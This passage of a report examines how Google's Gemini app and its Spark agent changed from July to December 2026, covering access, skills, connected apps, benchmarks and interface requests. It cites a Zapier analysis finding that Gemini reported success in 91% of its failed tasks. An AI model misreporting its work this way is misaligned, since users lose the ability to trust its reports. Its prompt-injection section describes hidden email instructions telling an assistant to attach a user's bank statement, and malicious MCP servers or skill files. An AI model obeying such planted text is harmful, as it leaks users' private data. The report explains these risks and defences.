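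Spark was not available everywhere at the end of July, although Google's round-up described it as available worldwide. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reported in September that people in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK still couldn't get it and that Google had given no reason. Five of the six countries that got free access in November had been on the list of exclusions in June, so an exclusion could end within months, though Europe's had not ended by September.

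### When an email gives the agent orders

A model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to read. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into an email, document or web page that an agent may open. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In the flight example, the attacker might send a fake booking confirmation. It contains an instruction below the flight times, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to find the user's latest bank statement and attach it to the itinerary. The user sees an ordinary email, but Gemini finds it in the search and reads the hidden text along with the rest. If Gemini treats that text as part of its task, it already has the access to carry it out, because the user has let it read the inbox and share files.

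Google describes similar attacks on Spark's help page, including one in which an agent takes private information from a person's emails and posts it on a public website. This attack depends on the agent being able to both read private information and send it out, and people want an agent that can do both. Each new connection can give the agent more private data, more text from strangers to read, or another way to send information out.

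Spark's confirmation requests are partly a defence against prompt injection. Google also restricts Spark's browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, and may hand control back to the user for passwords and payments. It also promised protection against prompt injection when it let Spark act inside the user's own Chrome browser, initially only in the United States, according to Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. In Chrome, Spark can reach sites where the user is already signed in, so a successful attack could do more harm.

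None of these defences is complete, and Google tells users so. It advises them to supervise important tasks closely and to avoid scheduling sensitive ones, since nobody may be there to stop a mistake. But Spark's main attraction is that it works while the user is away. More confirmations would make it safer but less useful, and a person who has approved 30 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

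Custom MCP connections are riskier than ready-made ones because Google can examine Canva's server before offering it to everyone, but it can't examine every server whose address users paste in. A malicious server could put misleading instructions in its replies or tool descriptions. Skills can also come as .md files (plain text with simple formatting), which Google names among the possible carriers of a prompt injection. A skill downloaded from a stranger could therefore contain harmful instructions for an agent with access to the user's email.

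This gives Google a good reason to widen access slowly, starting with adults who pay and have chosen to try an experimental feature. Google probably has other reasons too. Long agent tasks use a lot of computing power, which is expensive to give away, and rules differ between countries. Google hasn't explained how much each reason mattered.

### Skills and connections from July to December

Woodward had promised wider access to Spark's custom connections and skills, and more MCP connections. By early December, skills had spread the furthest.

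On 30 September, Google brought skills from Spark into the ordinary chat. Li (2026), in *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access*, reported that all users, including free ones, could call up a skill by typing a slash in the main prompt box. Tokuno (2026), in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*, announced for Google that skills would replace Gems, the customised versions of Gemini that people had made for repeated jobs. Unlike a Gem, which had to be opened separately, a skill works inside the current chat and can be combined with other skills.

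According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, the company planned to end support for Gems on personal accounts from November 2026, for businesses in March 2027 and for schools in June 2027, and to convert existing Gems into skills automatically. Users can also upload a skill as a file or ask Gemini to write one. GadgetBond's *Google Workspace gets custom AI skills across its apps* (2026) reported that Google extended custom skills to Gmail, Docs, Slides, Drive and Chat in November. Google therefore did what Woodward had promised on skills.

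The number of ready-made apps also grew. *Gemini is about to work with a lot more* (Sood, 2026) reported a batch in August that included Ticketmaster, the medical booking service Zocdoc and the website builder Wix. *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Airtable, Adobe, Peloton and SeatGeek followed in September. By late November Google was advertising more than 50 outside apps for its agent, up from the five it had announced for Spark at the end of June.

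Software companies had found it hard to see how to connect their products to Gemini. In August one vendor asked on Google's developer forum, in *How can third-party software vendors integrate with Gemini Spark*, whether there was a public programme or whether Google worked only by invitation. On 28 October, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) invited developers to sign up for a preview of a platform for building apps that work in Gemini and Google Search. *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search* (Li, 2026) quotes Google's description of the platform as a "unified way" for more developers to do this. The platform is still in preview, and its value to users will depend on how many apps developers build with it.

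On 15 September, Google (2026) released MCP connections to Salesforce, HubSpot, Asana and several other business services for Gemini in Workspace, a different product from the Gemini app. People use it through a side panel in Docs, Sheets and Slides, or in Google Chat. The connections are available to Pro and Ultra subscribers as well as businesses, and administrators can switch them off. The connections help someone who wants sales figures in a spreadsheet, but the release doesn't add custom connections to the Gemini app.

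Two changes to the app appeared in its code before Google released them. On 4 August, Android Authority's *Google could soon let you assign tasks to Spark* (2026) described an unfinished option for giving Spark a job from an ordinary chat. On 24 August, *Gemini is working on a ton of useful UI changes* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a "Customize" page for managing Spark's apps and skills.

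Both reached users about two months later, in altered form. Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, reported on 12 October that the app now had "Chat" and "Task" buttons above the prompt box, and that "Task" opened Spark. On 21 October, Google began to release the Customize menu for Gemini as a whole, on phones, computers and the web. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills*, found it working on the web that day, although Google warned that the rollout could take 15 days. In another teardown in September, Android Authority found a way to give Spark a task from the small Gemini panel that opens over other Android apps. It had to alter the app to see this, so the report shows only what Google was working on.

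The October redesign is also relevant to the Workspace request because it moved Spark, the agent with the most Workspace abilities, into the main screen. Users must still switch from Chat to Spark, which is now called Tasks, so someone who asks for an old email in Chat may not be using the system that Google improved first.

*Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reported that when Tasks became free in November, it also gained the ability to call businesses and buy things, and users could send it jobs by text or email. It needs approval before it gives out payment details or private account information, and users can set a budget. In Woodward's example, Gemini called two dealerships about a warning light in a minivan and found a service appointment that fitted his calendar. This took more steps than the flight request and involved phone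 calls with strangers. Businesses can refuse such calls, and other companies can stop people from using capabilities that Google adds. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and that United Airlines restricts AI agents on its site.

Custom MCP connections are the least widely available. *Gemini Web MCP Setup*, a guide from the software vendor Plushcap, described the restrictions in late July. Users had to be adults in the United States with a personal Google account, use Gemini in English and let Google keep a record of their activity. They could add a connection only on the web and use it only in Spark.

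In August ZoomInfo, which sells business contact data, told its customers that nearly the same conditions applied, and specified a Pro or Ultra subscription. Pro subscribers had gained access since Woodward's answer because they had gained Spark. ZoomInfo directed people with work accounts to Gemini Enterprise, a separate business product. For that product, Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store* instructs companies to register Gemini with the system that manages their employees' sign-ins, which takes much more work than pasting in an address.

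Google's November page for Tasks covers the 50 outside apps and uploading skills in some detail but doesn't mention custom MCP connections. Google may have opened these connections to free users when it opened Tasks to them, or it may have kept the August conditions. Among the people who asked in July to connect a server they chose themselves, wider access is confirmed only for American Pro subscribers.

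## Whether Gemini's actions became more reliable after July

The models inside the Gemini app became much better at using other software between July and December 2026. They improved on both Google's own tests and independent ones, so Google can reasonably claim that its models delivered the "noticeable gains soon" it promised in tool calls. The app's improvement is harder to judge because the available scores come mostly from models working in simulated software. Those scores don't show whether Google delivered the much better Workspace connection that Woodward promised everyone in the real app.

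### The models Google added

When Woodward answered users on 9 July, the app's everyday model was Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash to all app users on 21 July. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August, but only for part of the app. Its model card, a short technical description that Google publishes with a model, lists it for Spark and not for ordinary chat (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026).

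Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the app, Android Authority reported, and in Google Sheets, according to the technology site tbreak. On 13 October the same subscribers got Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

Google released three more Gemini 4 models in November. It recommends Carbon for the hardest and longest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work, and Neon, released on 18 November, for jobs in between. Willison (2026), a software developer who tries out new models on a blog, reproduced Google's table of who can use each model. In the app, Ultra subscribers get Carbon, Pro and Ultra subscribers get Neon, and everyone gets Hydrogen. The table omits Argon, and Willison remarked that Google was pretending it didn't exist.

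Free users had a long wait. Of the four models that Google released between July and October, they could use only 3.6 Flash.

The table compares each model with an earlier one. The tests differ between rows, so a higher number in one row than in another doesn't mean a better model.

| Model | In the app from | Who can use it | Test result | Earlier model, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Everyone | OSWorld-Verified: 83.0% | 3.5 Flash: 78.4% |
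| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Spark users | AutomationBench: 30.4% | 3.6 Flash: 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Pro and Ultra | DeepSWE v1.1: 73.7% | 3.7 Flash: 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Pro and Ultra | AutomationBench, operations tasks only: 68.0% | 3.7 Flash, all tasks: 30.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Ultra | AutomationBench-AA: 77.8% | 3.5 Flash: 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | Everyone | AutomationBench, finance tasks only: 59.2% | 3.6 Flash, all tasks: 17.0% |
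| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Pro and Ultra | AutomationBench-AA: 79.3% | 3.5 Flash: 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Live (voice) | 2 December | Everyone | Tau Voice v2: 79.6% | 3.8 Live: 65.1% |

DeepSWE consists of long software engineering tasks, so 3.8 Flash's result is weak evidence about how reliably Gemini handles email and calendars. The other tests are closer to what users complained about.

### What the tests involve

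Gemini already had a strong tool-use score when the complaints came in. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model scored 83.6% on MCP Atlas, a test of multi-step work through MCP, up from 62.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and ahead of the rival models in the comparison. On Toolathlon, a test of general tool use, it scored 56.5%, up from 49.4%. According to Google's evaluation notes (2026), the MCP Atlas scores came from the leaderboard of Scale AI, an outside company, and the team behind Toolathlon supplied the Gemini scores for that test. Despite these scores, tool calls were second on the July list, seven weeks after 3.5 Flash came out.

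The score tables for the next two Flash models include neither test, so they can't show whether tool use improved after July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) instead reports OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well the model operates a desktop computer. The score rose from 78.4% to 83.0%, so the failure rate fell by about a fifth. That gain is modest, and operating a desktop program is a slightly different skill from sending Google Calendar a correct request.

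AutomationBench, built by Zapier, a company that links business apps to each other, is the test closest to the July complaints. Shepard and Salimans (2026) argued in *AutomationBench* that earlier tests rarely combined three things that office work requires: coordinating several apps, finding the right commands without help, and following company policy.

According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task sets up a small simulated company with its own inbox, calendar, spreadsheets and customer records. The model gets one request and two tools. One tool searches the descriptions of about 500 commands and returns the five closest matches, and the other sends a command to an app. The model can take up to 50 steps but can't ask anyone a question.

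In Zapier's example, the model has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name. The deal is worth €120,000, and a spreadsheet holds an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the right amount is $156,000, not the $132,000 that the old rate gives. The policy on which team to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention. When the model stops, a program runs six checks on the records and the sent mail, including whether any of three wrong teams received a message. The checks don't use the model's own account of its work.

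Zapier counts one of these tasks as passed only if the model passes every check. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, as long as it breaks no "guardrail", such as the ban on emailing the wrong team. Its version has 657 tasks and nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 per task, according to the company's *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). With so many checks, Zapier's score is bound to be much lower than Artificial Analysis's.

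### How much the models improved

Google DeepMind reports that 3.7 Flash passed 30.4% of tasks on the strict measure, compared with 17.0% for 3.6 Flash. Zapier puts the usual variation between runs at about 1%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement was also larger than the model's general progress would suggest, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gave it 56 on a broad index of abilities, only four points more than 3.6 Flash.

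The Gemini 4 models scored higher still. Zapier publishes the leading results in six areas of business, using each model's best effort setting. Argon passed 68.0% of tasks in operations, 58.1% in sales, 45.0% in customer support and 39.2% in human resources. Even if it had failed every marketing and finance task, its average across the six areas would be about 35%, still above 3.7 Flash's. Carbon came first or second in five areas, and its average must be between 49% and 55%, depending on its human resources result. Google's best models therefore still fail about half of these tasks when every detail has to be right.

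Hydrogen is most relevant to the phrase "the whole app" because free users get it. It passed 59.2% of finance tasks, just behind Carbon's 60.0%. Finance had been the hardest area in July, when the models that Artificial Analysis tested completed only about a third of the objectives. Hydrogen's finance result is strong, but it covers only one area, and Hydrogen's general score in Google's own table (54) is lower than Carbon's (60) or Neon's (61).

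On Artificial Analysis's partial-credit measure, 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% on 6 July, two days before Woodward's question, behind two Claude models from Anthropic. By late November, Neon led with 79.3% and Carbon had reached 77.8%, according to Artificial Analysis's *AutomationBench-AA*. Zapier has released several versions of its test, and changes to the tasks may explain part of the 37-point rise, but probably not all of it.

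Carbon scored 77.8% even though it completed 94% of the objectives, so most of its lost points came from breaking guardrails. An equivalent error in the flight example would be Gemini sharing the itinerary with both the right Ana and the wrong one. A user who checked only that the right Ana got the document would think the task had succeeded.

Models also tend to report success when they have failed. In a Zapier analysis, this happened in 91% of Gemini's failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Anthropic's Opus. Zapier doesn't date the analysis or name the Gemini model, but GPT-5.4 was already old by July, so the 91% figure probably describes an earlier Gemini too.

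If Gemini failed less often, it would make fewer of these false reports, even if it still reported the same share of its failures as done. Suppose it completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 91% of its 20 failures as done. The user sees about 98 reports of success, of which about 18 are false. If Gemini completed 92 tasks instead, about 7 reports would be false. Users would have to check less often, but they would still have little warning of which reports to check.

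Google also reported an improvement in voice. According to its 2 December announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, which measures whether a voice agent can complete tasks during a spoken conversation. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 65.1%, so the new model failed about two-fifths less often. Everyone gets the new model in the app's Gemini Live mode, but Google obtained the score with the "high" thinking level and didn't specify in the announcement which level the app uses. The model was also released only three days before 5 December, too late to tell much about users' experience.

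### Why a better model may not make a better app

In AutomationBench, the model can look up any command that the simulated apps offer, but in the Gemini app it has only the tools Google has given it. If a Gmail tool returned 20 messages at a time and the flight email was the twenty-first, a better model might search again, but it couldn't read a message the tool hadn't returned. Google could also fix that tool and make the app far more useful without changing any model's benchmark score.

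A model in the test also starts with all the access it needs and works without interruption, whereas in the app the user may never have connected Workspace, or Spark may be waiting for approval.

Test instructions are also more exact than most people's requests. "Sort out my flight" could mean adding a calendar entry, checking in or getting a refund. Princeton's *Provider* page on Google's models has separate scores for this kind of problem. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 out of 1 for coping with faults but 0.88 for changes to the prompt. The app adds Google's own instructions to the user's request, which can also change how the model behaves.

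The last difference is how much computing power each user gets. When Willison asked Hydrogen for the same drawing at two effort levels, it produced 5,311 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) at "high" and 31,477 at "xhigh", nearly six times as many, and the second drawing was much better. Google meters use of the app by computing power, so it has a reason to choose lower effort for free users. But more effort doesn't always help. On AutomationBench-AA, Neon scored 79.2% at "high" and 79.3% at "xhigh".

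Subscribers can run into a similar problem, because a more reliable assistant could use up their usage limit sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) warns that the model may use more tokens to improve its results, especially at higher effort.

### What Google has reported about Workspace

Google's announcements since July mostly describe new things Gemini can do. *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (Google, 2026) includes hands-free inbox management in Gemini Live. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Argon arrived alongside new task management and connections to more than 40 apps, and that Google was promising better reasoning and writing with fewer clichés. None of these announcements gives a failure rate.

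The AutomationBench results are indirect evidence that Gemini's actions became more reliable. The test simulates Gmail and Google Sheets, among other apps, and the models that improved on it also choose the tools in the Gemini app. People who use Workspace probably got some of the gain. How much is unknown, because some of the failures they see come from the connection, the permissions or the search tool, and the test uses its own versions of these.

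Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed no separate card for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon in late November, which makes the outside testers' scores more valuable. A card wouldn't have shown whether the app's actions in Workspace became more reliable, because Google's cards describe models, not the app. To show that, Google would have to publish the share of a fixed set of Workspace tasks that the app completed in July and again in December, on both the free and paid plans.

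Complaints and praise from individual users can't replace that number. Google announced in August that the app had passed one billion monthly users. If each of them asked Gemini to do one thing a month, and 2% of those requests failed, there would be 20 million failures a month. Halving the failure rate would still leave 10 million, which could produce many angry posts.

### A test that readers can run

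Anyone with a spare Google account can test how reliably the Gemini app carries out actions. It is too late to test the app as it was in July, but a test now would give a baseline for judging Google's next update.

The tester first fills the account with invented emails, events, contacts and files, including a few traps of the kind that Zapier uses. Each request needs fixed wording and a pass condition written in advance. These would do as a start:

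| Request | Gemini passes only if |
|---|---|
| Find my booking reference for the London flight | It gives the reference from the current booking, not the cancelled one |
| Put that flight in my calendar | Google Calendar has one new event, with both times in the right time zones |
| Change the hotel budget in my trip spreadsheet to $900 | The right cell in Google Sheets has changed and no other |
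| Share the itinerary with Ana Lopez, view only | The sharing settings in Google Docs show her, with that permission, and not the other Ana |
| Find the email from my dentist | It reports that there is no such email, because the tester never put one there |

Each trial should start in a new chat, with the account restored to its original state. The tester approves any confirmation prompt, then opens the target app and checks the result. Gemini's message doesn't count as evidence, but the tester should record whether it indicated success, along with the date, the plan, the model, and whether the request went to Chat or to Tasks. The model matters because Google changes it often. Between 2 September and 18 November, the newest model available to Pro subscribers went from 3.8 Flash to Argon, then Hydrogen, then Neon.

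Small tests prove less than they seem to. Suppose Gemini succeeds in 40 of 50 trials before an update and in 46 of 50 afterwards. The success rate has gone from 80% to 92%, and there are fewer than half as many failures. But the 95% interval for the change is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 50) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.13,

or from about −1 to +25 percentage points. The update may have made a huge difference or none at all.

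For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 92%, the number of trials needed with each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.12² ≈ 127,

so 130 is a sensible target. At two minutes a trial, testing both versions would take nearly nine hours, and the app's usage limits would probably spread the work over several days. This is tedious for one person but easy for a magazine or a small group of volunteers.

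The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeats of the same request aren't. If Gemini always picks the wrong person named Ana, the fifth failure provides almost no information beyond the first. Running 26 different tasks five times each is therefore better than running five tasks 26 times each.

Some repetition is still worthwhile because two assistants with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose one assistant gets nine tasks right every time and always fails the tenth, while another fails any task one time in ten, without warning. Both score 90%. The first assistant's user soon learns to do the tenth task by hand, but someone who relies on the second for the same job every week has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting through eight weeks without a mistake.

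Princeton therefore scores consistency separately from accuracy. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 52.5% accurate and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 79.2% accurate, but overall consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. That score includes whether the model takes the same steps each time, which most users won't care about. Outcome consistency rose more, from 0.73 to 0.84. These gains all came before July, when users were still complaining. For the weekly job to have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, each attempt would need about a 98.7% chance of success.

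## Folders, Deep Research, message editing, dictation and scrolling

Five requests on the July list concerned everyday use: folders for chats, changes to Deep Research, the ability to edit any message, more accurate dictation and a fix for scrolling bugs. By early December 2026 Google had released several features similar to what people wanted, but no known release clearly delivers any of the five. The closest is a way to copy a chat into Gemini Notebook, which may cover part of the Deep Research request.

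### Folders for chats

The Gemini app keeps a user's past chats in one long list in the side panel. Someone who starts five chats a day has about 450 after three months, which makes an old tax question hard to find. Users had complained about this well before July. A reviewer at Android Authority had described scrolling through the long list and wished for folders. On Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new software, a user named Shah wrote that the interface was getting cluttered and asked others which of five improvements, including folders, Google should make next.

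Google's existing remedy was notebooks, which it launched on the web in April 2026 and brought to phones later that month. Google describes them in *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects* as "personal knowledge bases" that several of its products share. A notebook can hold chats, files, instructions, web links and pasted text, and Gemini takes all of this into account whenever the user chats inside it.

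A plain folder does much less than a notebook. Suppose someone has 20 chats about renovating a kitchen. A folder would group them under one name but keep each chat separate. In a notebook, the user could also upload the builder's quote, and Gemini could then use it to answer a question about tiles. This is very useful for a renovation, but less useful to someone who only wants 20 unrelated recipe chats out of the way and doesn't want an old curry recipe to affect an answer about bread.

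The July list included a request for "projects & folder organization". Notebooks meet the need for projects quite well. Li pointed out in *Gemini app rolls out notebooks to Android as iOS gets Liquid Glass* that they can also serve as simple folders, since a menu beside each chat lets the user add it to a notebook. But notebooks have rules that a folder wouldn't need. Free users can put up to 50 sources in each notebook, AI Plus subscribers 100, Pro subscribers 300 and Ultra subscribers 600.

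Notebooks in the Gemini app are connected to NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook. According to a June version of Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, a change to a notebook's name, sources or instructions in one product also appears in the other. Notebooks that the user has shared with someone in NotebookLM don't appear in the Gemini app, and people with work or school accounts couldn't use notebooks in the app. Deleting a notebook deletes its chats in both products, so a person who uses notebooks as labels and removes one to tidy the side panel would lose the conversations.

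9to5Google wrote of Woodward's promise to rethink notebooks that Google had clearly wanted to tie them to NotebookLM, but people also wanted something more basic. A fair test of the new design is therefore whether users can put existing chats into a named group and later delete the group without deleting the chats.

Google's first releases were for its research tool rather than the Gemini app. On 16 July it renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook but kept it as a separate product. Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026) said the new name reflected plans for the tool to do more across Google's products. A few days later the tool gained Collections, a way to organise a growing research library. Vargas (2026), in *Gemini Notebook’s new Collections arrive*, judged them "more limited than a proper folder system". Collections also didn't address the July complaint, which was about chats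 in the Gemini app.

The app's chat list changed in September. In the August teardown that also revealed the Customize page, Oberoi and AssembleDebug had found filters for recent chats and separate sections for pinned and recent ones. Five weeks later, on 28 September, Li reported that filters were reaching phones as part of the simpler side panel. The choices were All, Ready, Needs attention and In progress. These sort chats by how far Gemini has got with a task, which helps someone who has given it several long tasks but not someone looking for every chat on one topic.

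In October Google made Gemini Notebook a connected app. Users can now type "@Gemini Notebook" in a chat and ask Gemini to create a notebook, list its sources or answer a question from it. McNeal (2026), in *You can now manage Gemini Notebooks directly from your Gemini chats*, reported that this was available immediately to users with personal accounts and Workspace customers. One of Google's suggested requests is to add "a copy of this chat" to a notebook. The original presumably stays in the chat list, so this would not make the list shorter.

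Android Authority found more work on the chat list in three teardowns that autumn. *Gemini could soon make it easier to purge old, unwanted conversations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 26 October 2026) described a tool for deleting several chats at once. At the time, users had to delete them one by one. *Gemini could soon make it easy to find chats* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 19 November 2026) described a filter for chats that contain an unsent draft.

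In the third and most relevant teardown, on 23 November, *Gemini could soon let you archive old chats instead of deleting them*, Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026) found that a long press on a chat would bring up an Archive button. Archived chats would leave the main list but stay available through a filter in the side panel. They thought the feature looked polished enough that Google would probably release it. Archiving would reduce clutter, but it would only separate visible chats from hidden ones.

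The same code contained a section called Spaces. When the reporters chose to create a new space, the app switched to its Task tab and entered the words "Help me create a space", but sending them didn't create one. The reporters speculated that Spaces might resemble a ChatGPT feature of the same name, in which people and the AI edit shared documents. Google hasn't explained Spaces, which could equally be the new home for projects that Woodward had in mind.

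All three teardowns are the weakest grade of evidence, but they show that Google was still working on the chat list in late November. Nearly five months after Woodward promised to report back on the redesign, no such report has been found, and users still have only notebooks.

### Deep Research

Deep Research takes minutes instead of the seconds an ordinary chat reply takes, because Gemini draws up a plan, runs many searches, reads the results, searches again where it finds gaps, and writes a long report with links to its sources. The app runs this as a separate job so that the user can leave and come back.

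The amount of text is another reason to keep the research job separate from the chat. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that Gemini reads 80 web pages of 1,500 words each and writes a 4,000-word report. The pages total 120,000 words, 30 times the length of the report. If every later message in the chat included all of that material, even "make the summary shorter" would be slow and expensive. The app can avoid this by passing on only the report, but then the model that answers the next question won't have access to anything Gemini read and left out.

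One of the two requests was to let users switch between Deep Research and the ordinary Flash and Pro models within a single chat. For example, someone might have Gemini research heat pumps, ask Flash a quick question about one paragraph, and then start a second round of research on installation costs. Without switching, they have to copy the report into a new chat or wait for another long research job to get a short answer.

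Users could already switch between ordinary models. When the choices were 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, 9to5Google reported a redesign that let users pick a different model for the next prompt in the same conversation. Google's general help page from August 2026 explains how to choose Flash-Lite, Flash or Pro from a menu in the text box. Deep Research is missing from that menu because it is a mode that combines a model with search and a program that manages the job. Adding it to the menu would be easy, but it would be harder to decide what information about their work to pass between Deep Research and the ordinary models.

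To meet this request, Google would have to let users switch from a finished report to Flash and back to Deep Research without pasting anything. The second research job should also build on the first. There is no known announcement of such a change.

The second request was for a way to export reports to NotebookLM, where users could ask questions about a report alongside other documents or turn it into a podcast. In July, users could do this indirectly by saving the report from Gemini as a Google Docs file, then adding that file to a notebook from Google Drive. They could also add the whole chat to a notebook, and according to Google's help page, the chat would then appear in NotebookLM.

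A source, though, is a document that the research tool can search and cite, while a chat about heat pumps contains the report along with the user's false starts, Gemini's questions about the plan, and any later corrections. Those extra messages get in the way for someone who wants to compare the report with three academic papers.

The October connection to Gemini Notebook makes the move easier because the user no longer has to leave the conversation. Google listed its example of copying a chat under adding, updating and deleting sources, so the copy apparently becomes a source. But Google's examples don't mention Deep Research. The app presents a research report as a separate, long document, and it isn't clear whether a copy of the chat includes the report's full text and links.

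A reader with a Gemini account could settle this in a few minutes by running a short research job, asking Gemini to add the report to a notebook, and checking in Gemini Notebook whether the new source contains the report's last paragraph and working links. If it does, Google has in effect delivered the export, though without a button for it. Woodward promised only to "figure something out", and a reliable copy would fulfill that promise.

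Until someone publishes such a check, the export counts as possible partial delivery.

### Editing a message

When someone edits an early message in a chat, the later messages no longer fit. For example, in a six-message chat, a user asks Gemini for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon, then for a restaurant for each evening, and then for the cost of the trip. Gemini answers each request in turn, and in its last message estimates €900.

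The user then remembers that the trip lasts four days and corrects the first message. The itinerary is now a day short, there is no restaurant for the fourth evening, and the estimate is too low. If the five later messages stayed in the chat, they would contradict the corrected one, and Gemini would base every new answer on the whole conversation, including the contradictions. Apps therefore usually generate a new reply to the edited message and remove the old later messages from view. Apps differ in whether the user can get those messages back.

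| What the user does | What the open chat then contains | What happens to the original six messages |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the first message in an app that overwrites | The corrected request and a new itinerary | The app discards them |
| Edits the first message in an app that forks | The corrected request and a new itinerary | The user can return to them with an arrow beside the message |
| Branches after the fourth message | Copies of the first four messages, including the mistake | They stay in the original chat |

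The last row describes a feature Gemini already had. Google began releasing "Branch in new chat" on 22 April 2026, according to Jetstream (2026). Users can scroll back to any point in a conversation and continue from there in a new chat, leaving the original unchanged. Android Authority, which had found the feature in the app's code in March, said people could use it to experiment with prompts or compare answers without starting again.

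Branching lets people explore an alternative but doesn't correct anything. People can still use it in place of editing. To change the third message in the Lisbon chat, the user branches after the second and types a corrected third. To change the first, they open a new chat. This works like an edit that forks, except that the user has to retype or paste the message and ends up with another chat in the list. Five corrections would leave five extra chats, which makes the lack of folders more annoying.

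Gemini also had an edit button before July. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, a user clicks an icon beside a prompt, changes the text and clicks Update, and Gemini writes a new response. Google doesn't say there which prompts have the icon. *Mastering Gemini's Memory*, a blog post by the software vendor Workalizer, reports that users could edit only their latest prompt and wanted to edit older ones. That fits the wording of the July request and Google's April page *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, which limits regeneration to the most recent response.

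The existing edit button may also have erased the text it replaced. Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) compared the three assistants on 5 May. ChatGPT and Claude kept both versions of an edited message and let the user switch between them. Gemini replaced the old prompt and its answer, and the user could not recover them. The test changed a question about British desserts to one about German desserts, and the result was the same in Gemini's Fast and Thinking modes.

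This evidence is weak because Anthropic's model Claude drafted the article for a small website and the test covered little more than one exchange. According to the article, Gemini's button had worked differently a few weeks earlier, copying the old prompt into the text box and leaving the original exchange unchanged. Google could easily have changed it again since May.

If edits still overwrote the old version, adding the button to every message would make editing riskier. A user who edits the latest prompt loses one answer, but a user who edited the first prompt of the Lisbon chat would lose five messages. Woodward didn't promise that the app would save the old version, so Google would keep its word if users could edit all their own messages and still branch a chat. It would be much safer, though, if each edit created a new branch.

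Workalizer argues that editing older messages would require major changes to Google's systems. That seems doubtful, because branching already copies a conversation up to any earlier point, and an edit needs little more than that copy and a new message. Actions in other apps are a more serious obstacle. If the third message had told Gemini to put the itinerary in Google Calendar, editing it wouldn't remove the events, and Gemini might add a second set. Google already makes a similar exception for alternative drafts, which users can view for some replies but not for those Gemini produced with the help of apps.

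Google did release a file editor in the autumn. Schenck (2026), in *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web*, reported on 29 October that people could preview a document Gemini had made and ask for changes in the preview. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains an in-chat editor for PDFs, Docs and Sheets*, added that people could edit only PDFs on phones and had to use the web to edit slide decks, Markdown (.md) files and code.

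Editing a file is separate from editing a message, though headlines about editing in Gemini chats make the two easy to confuse. If Gemini had saved the Lisbon itinerary as a PDF, the user could add a fourth day to the file. The first message would still specify three days, and Gemini would still read it before answering the next question.

The November teardown about unsent drafts shows two more features that could be mistaken for message editing. One is a pencil icon that marks chats with a draft. The other is an option to edit the prompt that began a Gemini Live conversation before sharing it with someone else. Neither changes a message in an existing chat.

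There is no evidence that Google has released editing for older messages. *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」* (石井, 2026) lists the eleven new Gemini features that Google promoted in October, including the file editor, skills, an app for Windows and the link to Gemini Notebook, but not message editing. Google would probably have promoted message editing if it had released it that month, so its absence suggests that it wasn't released in October, but doesn't rule out other months.

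### Dictation

Dictation turns the user's speech into text in the prompt box. In December, Google reported better scores for Gemini Live, but those scores come from spoken conversations, so they don't measure how accurately the app takes dictation.

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. To calculate it, a tester compares the transcript with what the person really said, and counts the words that the software replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). The total is then divided by the number of words spoken (*N*):

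word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

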